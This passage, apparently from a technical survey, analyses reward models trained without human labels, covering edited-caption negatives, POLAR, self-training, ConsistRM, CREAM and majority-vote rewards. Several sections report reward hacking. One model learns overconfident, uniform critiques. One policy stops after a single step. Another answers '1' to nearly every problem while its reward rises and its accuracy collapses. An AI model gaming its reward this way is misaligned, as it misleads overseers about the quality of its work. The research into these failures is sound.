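The formula describes what training rewards, which only approximates what a real scorer learns. It leaves out the comparisons between a caption and its own altered copy, which make up an eighth of the loss. In an example with two captions, including these comparisons lowers the ideal margin from 2.77 to 2.40. The formula also assumes that every negative could have been an original for the same image, which is false for most captions of other images. A weighted sum of activations also can't represent every density ratio. Its weights reflect the average difference between originals and negatives,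 and the pairs it still ranks badly count more in that average.

### Why unrelated negatives teach topic rather than accuracy

When the negatives are captions of other images, q(y | x) is how common caption y is overall. The ideal score then measures how much more likely the caption is with this image than in general (the pointwise mutual information), and so whether the caption is on topic.

Suppose 90% of captions are accurate, whatever the image. The negatives are then as accurate as the originals, so accuracy cancels out of the ratio, and a correct and an incorrect caption about the same horses get the same score. Now suppose each negative is instead an edited copy of the original, with correct captions made incorrect and incorrect ones made correct. The accurate version is the original in 90% of these pairs, so the ideal margin in its favour is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. A model can therefore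 learn accuracy from edited copies even when some of the originals are wrong.

The experiments fit this account. The scorer from the first section whose negatives were all captions of other images reached 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, despite its 99% training accuracy. The untrained model scored 56.3%, and a scorer trained on altered captions scored 58.2%. The same contrast appeared when the answers were generated images. Training with negatives made for other prompts gave 52.7% on MMRB2, slightly below the 53.2% from always guessing the more common label. Training with images that had one planted change gave 56.0%.

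Fan and colleagues' rejected continuations also come from other documents, so their ideal score measures association too. Their results are better on mathematics, probably because accuracy there depends on the prompt. "The height is 16 feet" is correct after the question about the room and wrong after almost any other, so an answer that fits the prompt is also more likely to be right. This link is much weaker for qualities such as politeness or clarity, which an answer can have after any prompt.

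### Authorship and length

The density ratio implies that a scorer can learn to recognise the author when originals and negatives have different authors. This explains why the scorer from the first section, which ranked human captions above the policy's own, scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench. Both answers in each benchmark pair come from models, and the answer it scored as more human was usually the worse one.

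In all four captioning tests of best-of-16 selection, it also chose captions that mentioned absent objects more often than random selection did, for example in 42.2% of cases compared with 37.0%.

A control experiment supports authorship as the cause. Li and colleagues trained another scorer to rank the policy's captions above altered copies of them. It reached 68.9% on the benchmark, the same as a scorer trained on human captions and their altered copies. Model-written text therefore causes no problem when both captions in a pair have the same author.

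Length was harder to control. About two thirds of the altered captions are exactly as long as the original, yet the scorers still learned to use length. On one part of Multimodal RewardBench that is especially sensitive to length, the scorer built on the 2-billion-parameter model got 99.8%, while the one built on the 8-billion-parameter model got 18.7%. In a related test with several random seeds, the smaller model's scores fell as answers grew longer, and the larger model's scores rose.

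When a caption and its altered copy have the same length, comparing them gives no information about whether length should matter. Comparisons between captions of different images then determine how the scorer treats length, and nothing in the loss makes it ignore length. The same applies to any other feature held constant within each pair.

### Equal benchmark scores, different rewards

The choice of edits can also change what a scorer learns without changing its overall benchmark score. Li and colleagues sorted their altered captions with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. They trained one scorer on 15,000 pairs whose edits clearly lowered the CLIP score and another on 15,000 pairs whose edits barely changed it.

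The two scorers were almost level on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. The second scorer did better on the part of VL-RewardBench that tests for false descriptions of images, with 78.4% to the first's 72.0%, but worse on reasoning, with 56.8% to 63.4%.

The 6.4-point gap on the test of false descriptions, which has 749 pairs, is nearly three standard errors. The gap on the reasoning test, which has only 317 pairs, is less than two. The split also mixes where the edits were with what they changed. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, so the 43% of edits that come later can't affect its score. Part of the difference between the scorers could therefore come from the edits' position. Either way, the two sets of edits produced different rewards, and one benchmark did not distinguish them.

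The scorers ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. But in best-of-N selection, when they chose among 16 captions from a policy, their choices mentioned absent objects at least as often as the policy's default caption did. A perfect selector would have reduced the rate from 35–40% to below 10%. Detecting a planted error was evidently much easier than finding the most accurate of several different captions.

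When an edit left the caption true, the smaller scorer preferred the original only 51% of the time, so it had not simply learned to detect edited text. A judge that used the model's own probability for each caption preferred the original 91% of the time, so it responded strongly to wording as well as truth.

### Where labels still enter

Li and colleagues used a labelled benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, to choose the layer of the network. This choice mattered more than any change they made to training. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the chosen layer beat the last layer by 5.8 points on the benchmark's main categories, while changes to the loss, the amount of data or the order of training moved the result by at most 1.4 points.

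Only part of this advantage carries over to other tests. On VL-RewardBench, which was not used to choose the layer, the same layer was 2.1 points better than the last layer. For GLM-4.1V-9B, a model from another family, the advantage was 6.4 points on Multimodal RewardBench and 0.4 on VL-RewardBench.

The last stage brings in more labels and replaces the edited captions with the policy's own mistakes. The policy writes several answers, and automatic checks sort them into right and wrong. The checks look for objects in captions that are not in the image, and compare answers to questions with the correct answers. They take few resources to run, but they depend on existing lists of objects and correct answers.

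Captions chosen by a scorer trained on 3,462 such pairs mentioned absent objects 5.1 points less often than the policy's default captions. On images that contributed no training pairs, the improvement was 4.1 points. The same check supplied both the labels and the measurement, so these results show fewer false mentions of objects but don't establish that the captions are more accurate in general.

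The new scorer did worse on VL-RewardBench (61.5%) than the one trained on edited captions (67.9%). This is consistent with the density ratio, because the two scorers learned from different comparisons. The new pairs resemble the choices in best-of-N selection, while the benchmark tests scorers on other models' mistakes.

### Telling policies apart

Another approach makes authorship the intended target. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, introduced POLAR, which learns to tell whether two answers come from the same policy. The reward model reads a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate, and scores how well the candidate matches the reference. To make a training example, the team samples two answers, A₁ and A₂, from one policy and a third, B₁, from another. The loss is

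−log σ(r(prompt, A₁, A₂) − r(prompt, A₁, B₁))

The candidate from the same policy as the reference should therefore score higher. The policies come from a large and varied pool of language models, so the supply of labelled comparisons is practically unlimited.

The motivation is also a density ratio. Reinforcement learning usually penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. Under that penalty, the reward that would lead to a given target policy is, up to a constant for each prompt, proportional to the log of

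(probability of the answer under the target policy) / (probability under the starting policy)

Dou and colleagues conclude that a reward model in effect measures the difference between two policies. They also point out that any standard for ranking answers has an opposite that reverses the ranking, so they leave the choice of standard until after pretraining.

By the same reasoning as for captions, the ideal POLAR score compares how likely the candidate is if the policy that wrote the reference also wrote it with how likely it is otherwise. Length, layout and favourite phrases are all evidence that the same policy wrote both. Correctness helps only when it distinguishes the policies. If a weak model wrote the reference, the loss trains the reward model to score a wrong answer from that model above a correct answer from a better one. The pretrained reward model can therefore guide a policy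 towards good answers only if someone supplies good references.

POLAR also needs human labels before use. Annotators rank three answers from a single policy as A, B and C, from best to worst. Further training then uses the best answer as the reference and teaches the model to score B above C:

−log σ(r(prompt, A, B) − r(prompt, A, C))

All three answers have the same author, so this stage has to teach differences in quality that authorship can't explain.

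In a test of human preferences, every model received the top-ranked answer to each question as a reference and had to choose the better of the next two. The 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR chose correctly on 81.0% of science and technology questions, compared with 54.8% for the best conventional reward model. For creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. The conventional models had not trained with references, and a version of POLAR without the pretraining was competitive on this test, so much of the advantage seems to come from learning to use references.

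Pretraining mattered more when the reward models were used to train a policy. The table gives average scores on 20 benchmarks for InternLM3-8B-Instruct, which scored 56.5 before this training.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Human rankings, no reference | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings and reference | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Human rankings, reference and pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

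Pretraining on authorship added 2 to 3 points. All the versions in the table used human rankings, so the comparison doesn't show how well the label-free stage would work alone. Training the policy to imitate the references directly left its average at 56.4, so the references alone were not enough.

Dou and colleagues also found that the pretraining loss, which measures how well the reward model recognises authorship, falls predictably by about 9% for every tenfold increase in parameters between 50 million and 1 billion. The 1.8-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions performed similarly on the preference test, but the larger one was better for training policies. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 47.4 to 56.3, while the smaller one raised it to 52.7.

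## Self-training: reward models that learn from their own labels

When the way a pair was made doesn't indicate which answer is better, a reward model can label the pair itself. In self-training, the model labels new pairs, keeps the labels it is most confident about and trains on them as if they were true. The updated model then labels the pairs again. Shrivastava and colleagues tested bootstrapped prompts, which follow the same cycle but put the model's labels in the prompt and keep the weights fixed.

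### How a pseudo-label changes the margin

A hard pseudo-label is 1 if the model scores A higher and 0 if it scores B higher. Substituting this label for y turns the labelled loss into −log σ(|m|), where m is the margin. This loss decreases as |m| grows, so each update moves the margin further from zero, as under entropy minimisation.

Pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation differ only in how strongly they push the margin. At margins of 0.2, 2 and 5, the slope of the pseudo-label loss has a magnitude of 0.45, 0.12 and 0.007, while the slope of the entropy has a magnitude of 0.05, 0.21 and 0.03. Pseudo-labels therefore push hardest on near-ties, where they are least reliable. A confidence threshold removes these pairs from training. For example, a threshold of 0.8 excludes every pair with a margin smaller than 1.39.

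The threshold does not remove confident errors. Suppose a scorer computes its margin by adding answer A's lead in quality to its lead in length, each with a weight of 1. A is the better answer in all ten pairs below, so a positive margin is correct. Each round keeps the pairs with a confidence of at least 0.8 and takes one gradient step of size 2 on their summed loss.

| Pairs | A's lead in quality, length | Margin at start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
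|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | +1, +1 | +2.0 | +4.9 | +4.6 |
| 5–6 | +1, −3 | −2.0 | −8.7 | −12.0 |
| 7–8 | +3, −2 | +1.0 | −2.3 | −6.9 |
| 9–10 | +2, −1 | +1.0 | −0.4 | −3.2 |

The scorer starts with eight correct rankings and two confident errors, pairs 5 and 6. Round 1 keeps the first six pairs, so four of its six labels are right. The right and wrong labels pull the weight on quality in opposite directions, but all six favour the longer answer. The weight on length rises to 3.4 and the weight on quality only to 1.5, which reverses the ranking of the last four pairs. The scorer is now confident enough about pairs 7 and 8 to include them in round 2, where only half of the eight labels are right. After that round, accuracy has fallen from 80% to 40% and average confidence has risen from 0.82 to 0.99.

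*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), which studies image classifiers, calls this kind of overfitting to a model's own mistakes confirmation bias. One of its remedies is to include a minimum number of labelled examples in every training batch. This can work because, at the start, a correct label on pair 5 would have a slope of 0.88, over seven times that of the wrong pseudo-label.

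### Semi-supervised reward modelling

He, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to language models in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*. Their reward model reads a prompt with two answers and predicts the letter of the better one. They first train it on a labelled seed, a small part of the data with human or other existing labels. In each of three rounds, the model then labels the remaining pairs, and they retrain it on the seed plus the pairs it labelled with a confidence of at least 0.8. Training restarts from the original language model each round, so a mistake from an earlier round persists only if the new pseudo-labels repeat it.

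He et al. warn that using every pseudo-label would produce a model no better than the one that supplied them. The labels record the old model's rankings, so a new model that fits them perfectly ranks every pair the same way. This argument assumes a perfect fit. In the ten-pair example, a single training step on all ten pseudo-labels would correct both errors, because the less confident pairs happen to favour quality over length. Training until the scorer fitted all ten labels would bring the errors back. A threshold makes the new model differ from the old one, but the new model may be better or worse.

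The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench in per cent. The first two models used about 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets. PairRM, a small model already trained to compare answers, used a different dataset and no labels.

| Model | Labelled seed | Before training | Seed only | After three rounds | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 pairs | 48.3 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
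| Llama-3-8B | 43,750 pairs | 52.0 | 68.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| PairRM (0.4B) | none | 58.0 | – | 70.1 | – |

Self-training closed about three quarters of the gap between training on the seed labels and training on the full labels for Gemma, and almost nine tenths for Llama. The number of retained pseudo-labels grew as the models became more confident. For Llama, it rose from about 51,000 in the first round to 308,000 in the third.

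Self-training helps less when the labelled seed is larger. Llama reached 83.7% when trained on 175,000 labelled pairs and no pseudo-labels, about the same as with a quarter of those labels and three rounds of self-training. He and colleagues therefore chose the smaller seed for Llama. In a separate one-round test with Gemma, accuracy rose steadily with the size of the seed, and was nearly as high with half the data labelled as with all of it.

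The average scores hide the models' reliance on a wrong feature. On RewardBench's ordinary chat comparisons, Gemma's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 94.4%, but on the hard ones it fell from 50.0% to 35.7%. He et al. attribute these opposite changes to length, since the ordinary comparisons favour long answers and the hard ones favour short answers. Gemma's drop came from training on the labelled seed, and self-training did not reverse it. PairRM's accuracy on the hard comparisons fell from 53.3% to 43.0% without any new labelled data, so in its case self-training caused the drop.

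Self-training can also correct a reward model's rankings, as well as strengthen them. PairRM's accuracy on safety comparisons rose from 39.8% to 88.9%. Because it ranked most safety pairs wrongly at the start, the improvement probably came from training on confident pairs of other kinds, which changed weights the model also uses to rank safety pairs.

He and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly trained first model could spread its errors through later rounds. They expect the threshold to prevent most of this, but it can only remove wrong labels that the model is uncertain about. Later methods add safeguards. *GRAM-R²* (2025), which trains a reward model to explain its choices, also discards pseudo-labels with poor explanations. *PerSPL* (2026), a method for personalised reward models, estimates confidence from labelled pairs only. After each round, it also replaces all the pseudo-labels and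 restarts the reward model from random weights.

All three of He and colleagues' models had outside supervision. Gemma and Llama had the labelled seed data and earlier instruction training, and PairRM had its original preference training.

### ConsistRM: repeated judgements and a memory

A model's stated probability is one measure of its confidence, and the agreement among its repeated judgements is another. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, use the second to train generative reward models, which write a critique of both answers before giving a verdict. Each time a pair comes up in training, the model judges it eight times:

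1. Each verdict for A counts as +1 and each verdict for B as −1. Their average is the current preference.
2. The average of the pseudo-labels the pair received earlier is the memory.
3. The sign of the current preference plus the memory becomes the new pseudo-label. If the sum is zero, the pair gets no label and no reward.
4. A verdict earns +1 if it matches the pseudo-label and −1 if it doesn't.
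5. Among the matching verdicts, those whose critiques are most similar in meaning to the others earn an extra 0.1.

If five of eight verdicts favour A, the current preference is +0.25. If the earlier labels were B, B and A, the memory is −0.33. The sum is negative, so the new label is B despite the majority for A. The memory smooths out brief fluctuations in the verdicts, but it also makes old mistakes harder to correct. When every earlier label was B, the memory is −1, and even eight verdicts for A only bring the sum to zero. The label can change to A on the following visit at the earliest, and training makes only four passes through the data.

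Liang and colleagues tested the method on five preference benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 72.5 |
| Majority vote of current verdicts | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM | 73.5 |
| ConsistRM without the critique reward | 72.2 |
| ConsistRM without current verdicts in the label | 72.3 |
| ConsistRM without the memory | 70.4 |

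ConsistRM also beat training with human labels on three other models, by 1.2 to 1.6 points. Removing its memory hurt performance the most, leaving the model slightly worse than before training. This version also did worse than plain majority voting, which has neither a memory nor a critique reward. Rewarding similar critiques may therefore be harmful when the labels are unstable, but the paper gives no error ranges, and gaps of about a point could be due to chance.

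Rewarding the model for confidence in its critiques worked worse than not rewarding the critiques at all. On two of the benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 68.2% with ConsistRM, 66.7% without any critique reward, and about 65.5% when Liang and colleagues rewarded the model's certainty about its own words instead of similarity. They attribute the lower score to reward hacking, with the model producing overconfident and increasingly uniform text.

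A model can write similar critiques and still reach different verdicts. In a published example, a user asks whether "the NHI" works top-down or bottom-up. One answer discusses national health insurance in general, and the other assumes that the user means Taiwan's. Both before and after training, the model describes the first answer as general and the second as specific in its critiques. It preferred the second answer before training, but afterwards it preferred the first, which matches the human label.

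Human labels influenced the choice of ConsistRM's training data, although the paper describes the method as free of human annotation. Liang and colleagues started from HelpSteer3, a human-labelled preference dataset, and removed every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label. A developer without labels could remove every pair with unanimous verdicts, but that would also remove the pairs the model consistently gets wrong. The starting models had also already been instruction-tuned.

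Pseudo-label accuracy rose from 80% to 91.5% during training. The remaining errors seem to have mattered little, since removing them lowered the average only from 73.5% to 73.3%.

### Errors that repetition cannot average out

Repeated judgements help when the errors are independent. If a judge has a 70% chance of choosing the better answer each time, a majority of nine verdicts is right 90% of the time. But if the judge ignores the content and chooses whichever answer comes first 70% of the time, a majority of nine favours the first answer 90% of the time. Repetition then strengthens the position bias, and a memory of earlier labels would preserve it if the order stayed the same.

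This happens with real judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini's did so on 17, which could be chance. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise finds that majority voting does not reliably improve a judge, because a model tends to make the same errors when it repeats a judgement.

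The bias is common enough to affect many pseudo-labels. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) presented pairs in both orders to four judges. The judges chose the same position both times, and therefore a different answer, in 24% to 53% of pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from the same family as the models ConsistRM trains, gave inconsistent verdicts on 44% of pairs.

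Swapping the answers for half of the verdicts removes the effect. In the example above, the judge that ignores content would favour A 70% of the time in one order and 30% in the other, which averages to a tie. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested balanced orders on a related bias, where judges favour certain positions in a list of possible scores. Ten judgements with balanced orders agreed with people better than ten in one order in 8 of 12 cases, mostly with strongly biased judges, and never did detectably worse. Scalar scorers are not affected by the order of the two answers.

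ConsistRM's reward does not compare the two response orders, yet the trained model became less sensitive to order. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 78.6% to 80.3% when it judged each pair in one order, but from 69.7% to 74.2% when a pair counted as correct only if the model judged it correctly in both orders. Liang and colleagues attribute this to better pseudo-labels, but they did not test that explanation separately.

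Swapping the order of the answers does not remove a preference for length, because the longer answer is longer in either position. The same is true of any other error the model makes in both orders. Detecting such errors requires a second signal that doesn't share them.

### Agreement between two signals in one model

Zhou and colleagues looked for this second signal inside the same model. One of their two rankings comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO implies a score for each answer y:

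r(y) = β log(probability of y under the policy / probability under a reference model)

In their experiments, β is 0.1. If training has raised the log-probability of A by 12 and that of B by 2, the margin is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the implied probability that A is better, P, is 0.73. The other signal, Q, is the probability that the same model names A when asked to judge the pair, averaged over two judging prompts and both orders of the answers.

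The loss is

loss = [P confident] × (KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q)) + [Q confident] × (KL(P ‖ Q) + H(P))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and H is the entropy. A bracket equals 1 if the signal gives either answer a probability above 0.7, and 0 otherwise. The confident signal is a fixed target for the other.

The entropy is there to stop the signals from agreeing at 0.5. It turns the first part of the loss into

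−Q log P − (1 − Q) log(1 − P)

This loss is linear in Q, so when P is above 0.5, it is lowest at Q = 1. With P = 0.8, the loss is 1.05 at Q = 0.4, 0.50 at Q = 0.8 and 0.22 at Q = 1. The judge therefore learns to be certain of the answer the implied score favours, instead of matching P.

The confidence threshold complicates Zhou and colleagues' claim that the loss rules out indifference. If both signals are 0.5, neither bracket is active and the loss is zero, its minimum. The loss excludes indifference only in that training does not lead there from confident agreement. Once one signal passes 0.7, the gradient moves the other towards certainty. If both are confident but disagree, each pulls the other back, and the loss may stop acting on the pair once both fall below the threshold.

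Ordinary self-rewarding lacks this agreement training. Its judge was only about 50% accurate for Mistral-7B and 60% for the instruction-tuned version on the RewardBench pairs where it gave a preference. Training Mistral-7B on the judge's labels alone left its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 at its starting value of 10.7%. Labels from the implied score alone raised it to 14.2%, and the combined method raised it to 24.9%.

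The instruction-tuned version shows that a model can appear to improve by learning a wrong feature, in this case length. After three rounds of training on the judge's labels, its uncorrected win rate had risen from 16.1% to 28.4%, but its answers were almost twice as long, and its length-corrected win rate had risen only from 23.5% to 24.0%. With the combined method, the corrected rate rose from 22.1% to 35.0%.

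The method still uses some outside supervision. Zhou and colleagues used 500 labelled preference pairs, which they turned into 2,000 training examples, to teach the model to judge. They also trained the base model on about 6,000 example answers. Because the model's two signals come from the same weights, both can still be wrong about the same pair, which then passes the agreement test.

### CREAM: agreement between successive rounds

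*CREAM* (Wang, He et al., 2024) compares the current model with the one from the previous round. The current model writes five answers to each prompt, and both models rank them by DPO's implied score. The consistency rate C is the share of the ten pairs of answers that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. It equals (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

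Training then uses the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt. A hard pseudo-label would give the higher one a probability of 1, but CREAM uses C:

loss = −C log σ(m) − (1 − C) log σ(−m)

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − C, so the loss is lowest at m = log(C/(1 − C)). With C = 0.8, this is 1.39, and an update shrinks any larger margin. The soft label therefore keeps the reward scale from growing without limit, much as the entropy bonus does in the unsupervised process reward model.

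CREAM is meant to make the model learn less from rankings of nearly equal answers, which tend to change between rounds. But C is an average over the whole dataset, so every pair gets the same soft label. Wang and colleagues also tried a separate rate for each prompt, and average accuracy after two rounds was slightly lower, at 82.2% compared with 83.4%. They attribute this to the noise in a rate based on only five answers. CREAM's benefit seems to come more from softening all the labels than from identifying doubtful pairs.

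A low consistency rate, C, can reverse the preference. Wang and colleagues report an average first-round rate of 0.39 in one place and 0.73 in another, and call the lower figure acceptable. But at 0.39, the loss is lowest at a margin of −0.45, which favours the answer the model ranked last. Their derivation does not cover this case because it treats the soft label as an ordinary label plus a pull towards one half, which can never take C below 0.5.

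The table compares CREAM with ordinary self-rewarding, which uses hard labels, on Llama-3-8B. It gives average accuracy (%) on five tests of reasoning, science and school mathematics.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.1 | 82.7 |

Hard labels helped for one round and then did increasing damage. CREAM peaked in the third round and lost only a point afterwards. Giving the hard-label loss less weight was less effective, reaching 81.3% after two rounds.

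For a weaker starting model, Llama-2-7B, agreement between rounds helped much less than outside information. After two rounds, its score had fallen from 49.4% to 40.1% with hard labels and risen to 50.5% with CREAM. It rose to 59.4% when a separately trained reward model ranked the responses with the help of the tasks' correct answers.

The consistency rate is also a poor guide to accuracy. It rose to 0.92 in the second round, although the models ranked no more than about 70% of test pairs correctly. Each model trains on preferences from its predecessor, so the two are likely to agree even where both are wrong.

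CREAM needs no preference labels, but it starts with about 3,400 human-written examples and a model already trained to follow instructions. Some of its training prompts also come from the same tasks as the tests, without the answers. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the base version of Llama-3-8B, which had no earlier instruction training. It scored 34.5% after training on the human examples and 42.7% after two rounds of CREAM. The instruction-tuned version scored about twice that before self-training began.

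## Policies trained against label-free rewards

CREAM's model learns from answers it generates itself, as does any policy in reinforcement learning. Training moves the policy towards whatever answers the reward overrates, even if they were rare in the test data, so high accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs doesn't show that a reward is safe to train on.

Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to a kind of bad answer that the policy writes 1% of the time. The flaw would barely affect accuracy on pairs of the policy's answers. But in best-of-N selection with N = 32, at least one such answer appears among the candidates 28% of the time, and it wins. Reinforcement learning can go further. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

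(probability under the starting policy) × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the bad answers score 5β higher than all the others, their share rises from 1% to 60%. At 8β it reaches 97%.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of selection on programs that a small Qwen3 model both wrote and judged. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that passed hidden tests. When the judge chose among 16 programs, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

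Training on label-free rewards has had mixed results. The Claude assistants trained on ICM's labels compared well with human-supervised ones, but one policy trained on the unsupervised process reward model learned to stop after a single correct step.

### Rewarding the majority answer

The majority-vote reward needs no reward model. The policy answers a problem several times, and the most common final answer serves as the pseudo-label. If the policy is asked how many diagonals a hexagon has and counts each one twice in most of its answers, the pseudo-label will be 18, although the correct answer is 9.

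1. The policy writes eight solutions. Four end in 18, three in 9 and one in 12.
2. The most common answer, 18, becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The four solutions that end in 18 get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.
4. Training subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. The result is each solution's advantage.
5. The update makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

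| Final answer | Solutions | Advantage from the majority vote | Advantage from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| 9 | 3 | −1.00 | +1.29 |
| 12 | 1 | −1.00 | −0.77 |

The vote pushes the policy away from the correct answer, so 18 is likely to win by more next time. Once all eight solutions agree, every advantage is zero, so the vote gives no signal to correct the mistake.

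*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by an unlucky sample from errors caused by a policy whose most likely answer is wrong. Sampling more solutions makes the first kind less likely but can't correct the second. The second kind can't be detected from the votes alone, because a wrong answer can win by a wide margin.

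Wang and colleagues trained five models on the questions from six benchmarks, without the answers, and reported accuracy at the end of training instead of at its peak. The majority-vote reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 74.0% to 79.5% on MATH500. But it lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, and training collapsed in three of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. With an entropy reward, training collapsed in 11. Their method, which makes more cautious updates where the vote is split, matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of the 30 combinations, but it can't help when a wrong answer has a clear majority.

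Outside evidence can correct a wrong majority vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns each solution into a short program, runs it and checks whether the result matches the solution's answer. Solutions that pass count for more in the vote. In the hexagon problem, if verified solutions counted double and only the three correct ones passed, the correct answer, 9, would beat 18 by six votes to four.

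On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% with these checks and 15.8% with plain majority voting. On the easier MATH-500, the gain was 1.6 points, smaller than the variation between evaluation runs. Liao and colleagues found that wrong majorities are much more common on harder problems, so the checks have more to correct there. Like JURY-RL's formal proofs, the checks only work for answers that a program can test.

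### How one answer took over

Collapse under this reward has been reported before. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues studied majority-vote training in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites that work for both gains close to those from true rewards and a later collapse.

*Don't Peek at the Answer*, from August 2026, reports a case of same-label collapse in a policy. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems, with eight solutions per problem, and the policy learned to answer "1" to almost every problem. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of a maximum of 2 (one point for matching the majority and one for a readable answer), while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The correct answer is 1 for about 2.4% of the problems, so the policy's remaining accuracy was a coincidence.

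The policy's reasoning stayed largely intact. In one published example, it correctly derives that a sum is −5/3 but then answers 1. The reward depends only on the final answer, while the penalty for moving away from the starting policy adds up over every token that changes. Changing one or two tokens at the end therefore wins the vote with the smallest penalty.

To fix this, the team leaves the answer tokens out of the update, so the reward can change only the reasoning before them. In the full method, the policy also compares its solutions in pairs, which gives extra votes. The table shows average accuracy (%) on nine benchmarks.

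| Model | Majority vote, best checkpoint | Answer tokens left out | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

The first column makes majority voting look better than it is, because it reports the best checkpoint. Leaving out the answer tokens removes one shortcut, but reasoning that leads to a wrong majority answer still earns a reward. The method works to the extent that changing a whole line of reasoning is harder than changing one number.

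Stronger models seem to degrade less. Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 76.3% to 79.8% under majority voting and then fell to 75.1%, slightly below where it began. With the answer tokens left out, it finished at 80.3%.

A similar collapse occurred on open-ended writing tasks, where the team rewarded low entropy in the answer instead of agreement. The policy learned to answer nearly every prompt with three dots.

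### Why wrong votes often cancel out

Majority voting works surprisingly often given these failures. In October 2026, Wilson and colleagues explained this by looking at a whole batch of problems instead of one. The model's weights are shared, so each update combines the effects of hundreds of problems. At practical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in a policy's output on a problem comes from that problem's own gradient, and the rest comes from the other problems.

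Wrong votes therefore matter mainly when they push the policy in the same direction. Suppose true labels would push the policy one unit in a common direction on each of 256 problems, for a total of 256 units, and wrong votes change the push on 77 of those problems by three units each. If the changes point in unrelated directions, they add up like a random walk, to about 3 × √77 = 26 units. If they all point the same way, they add up to 231 units. Larger batches reduce the first kind of error relative to the signal, but not the second.

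Wilson and colleagues tested this by computing the updates that different rewards would produce from the same answers. They estimated the cosine between each reward's expected update and the expected update from a reward based on the true answers, where 1 means the same direction. For majority voting, the estimates lay between 0.997 and 1.013 on five models (sampling noise can push an estimate above 1). In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update favoured correct answers on 82% of them.

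They also corrupted true labels on purpose. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True labels, some flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True labels, more flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| A conventional reward model | – | 0.982 |
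| Answer length alone | – | −0.415 |

Flipping by length marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. These systematic errors ruined the direction, although random errors at the same rate left it intact. This matters for reward models trained without labels, because one that learns the wrong feature makes the same kind of mistake on every prompt.

The analysis covers only mathematics problems with a single correct answer and one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with results up to step 20. Even in this setting, training with true answers raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 solutions from 74.7% to 84.5%, while the majority-vote reward raised it to only 77.2%. The gains in single-solution accuracy were much closer, at 26 points with true answers and 24 with the majority-vote reward. Majority-vote training mostly taught the policy to give in one attempt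 an answer that it could already reach by voting.

The analysis also does not contradict the collapse onto "1". An answer that wins the vote on many unrelated problems is a shared error, because each win makes that answer more likely on every problem. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when training returns to the same problems and the errors accumulate. *Don't Peek at the Answer* made several passes through its 7,500 problems. In Wilson and colleagues' run, errors from successive steps already added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

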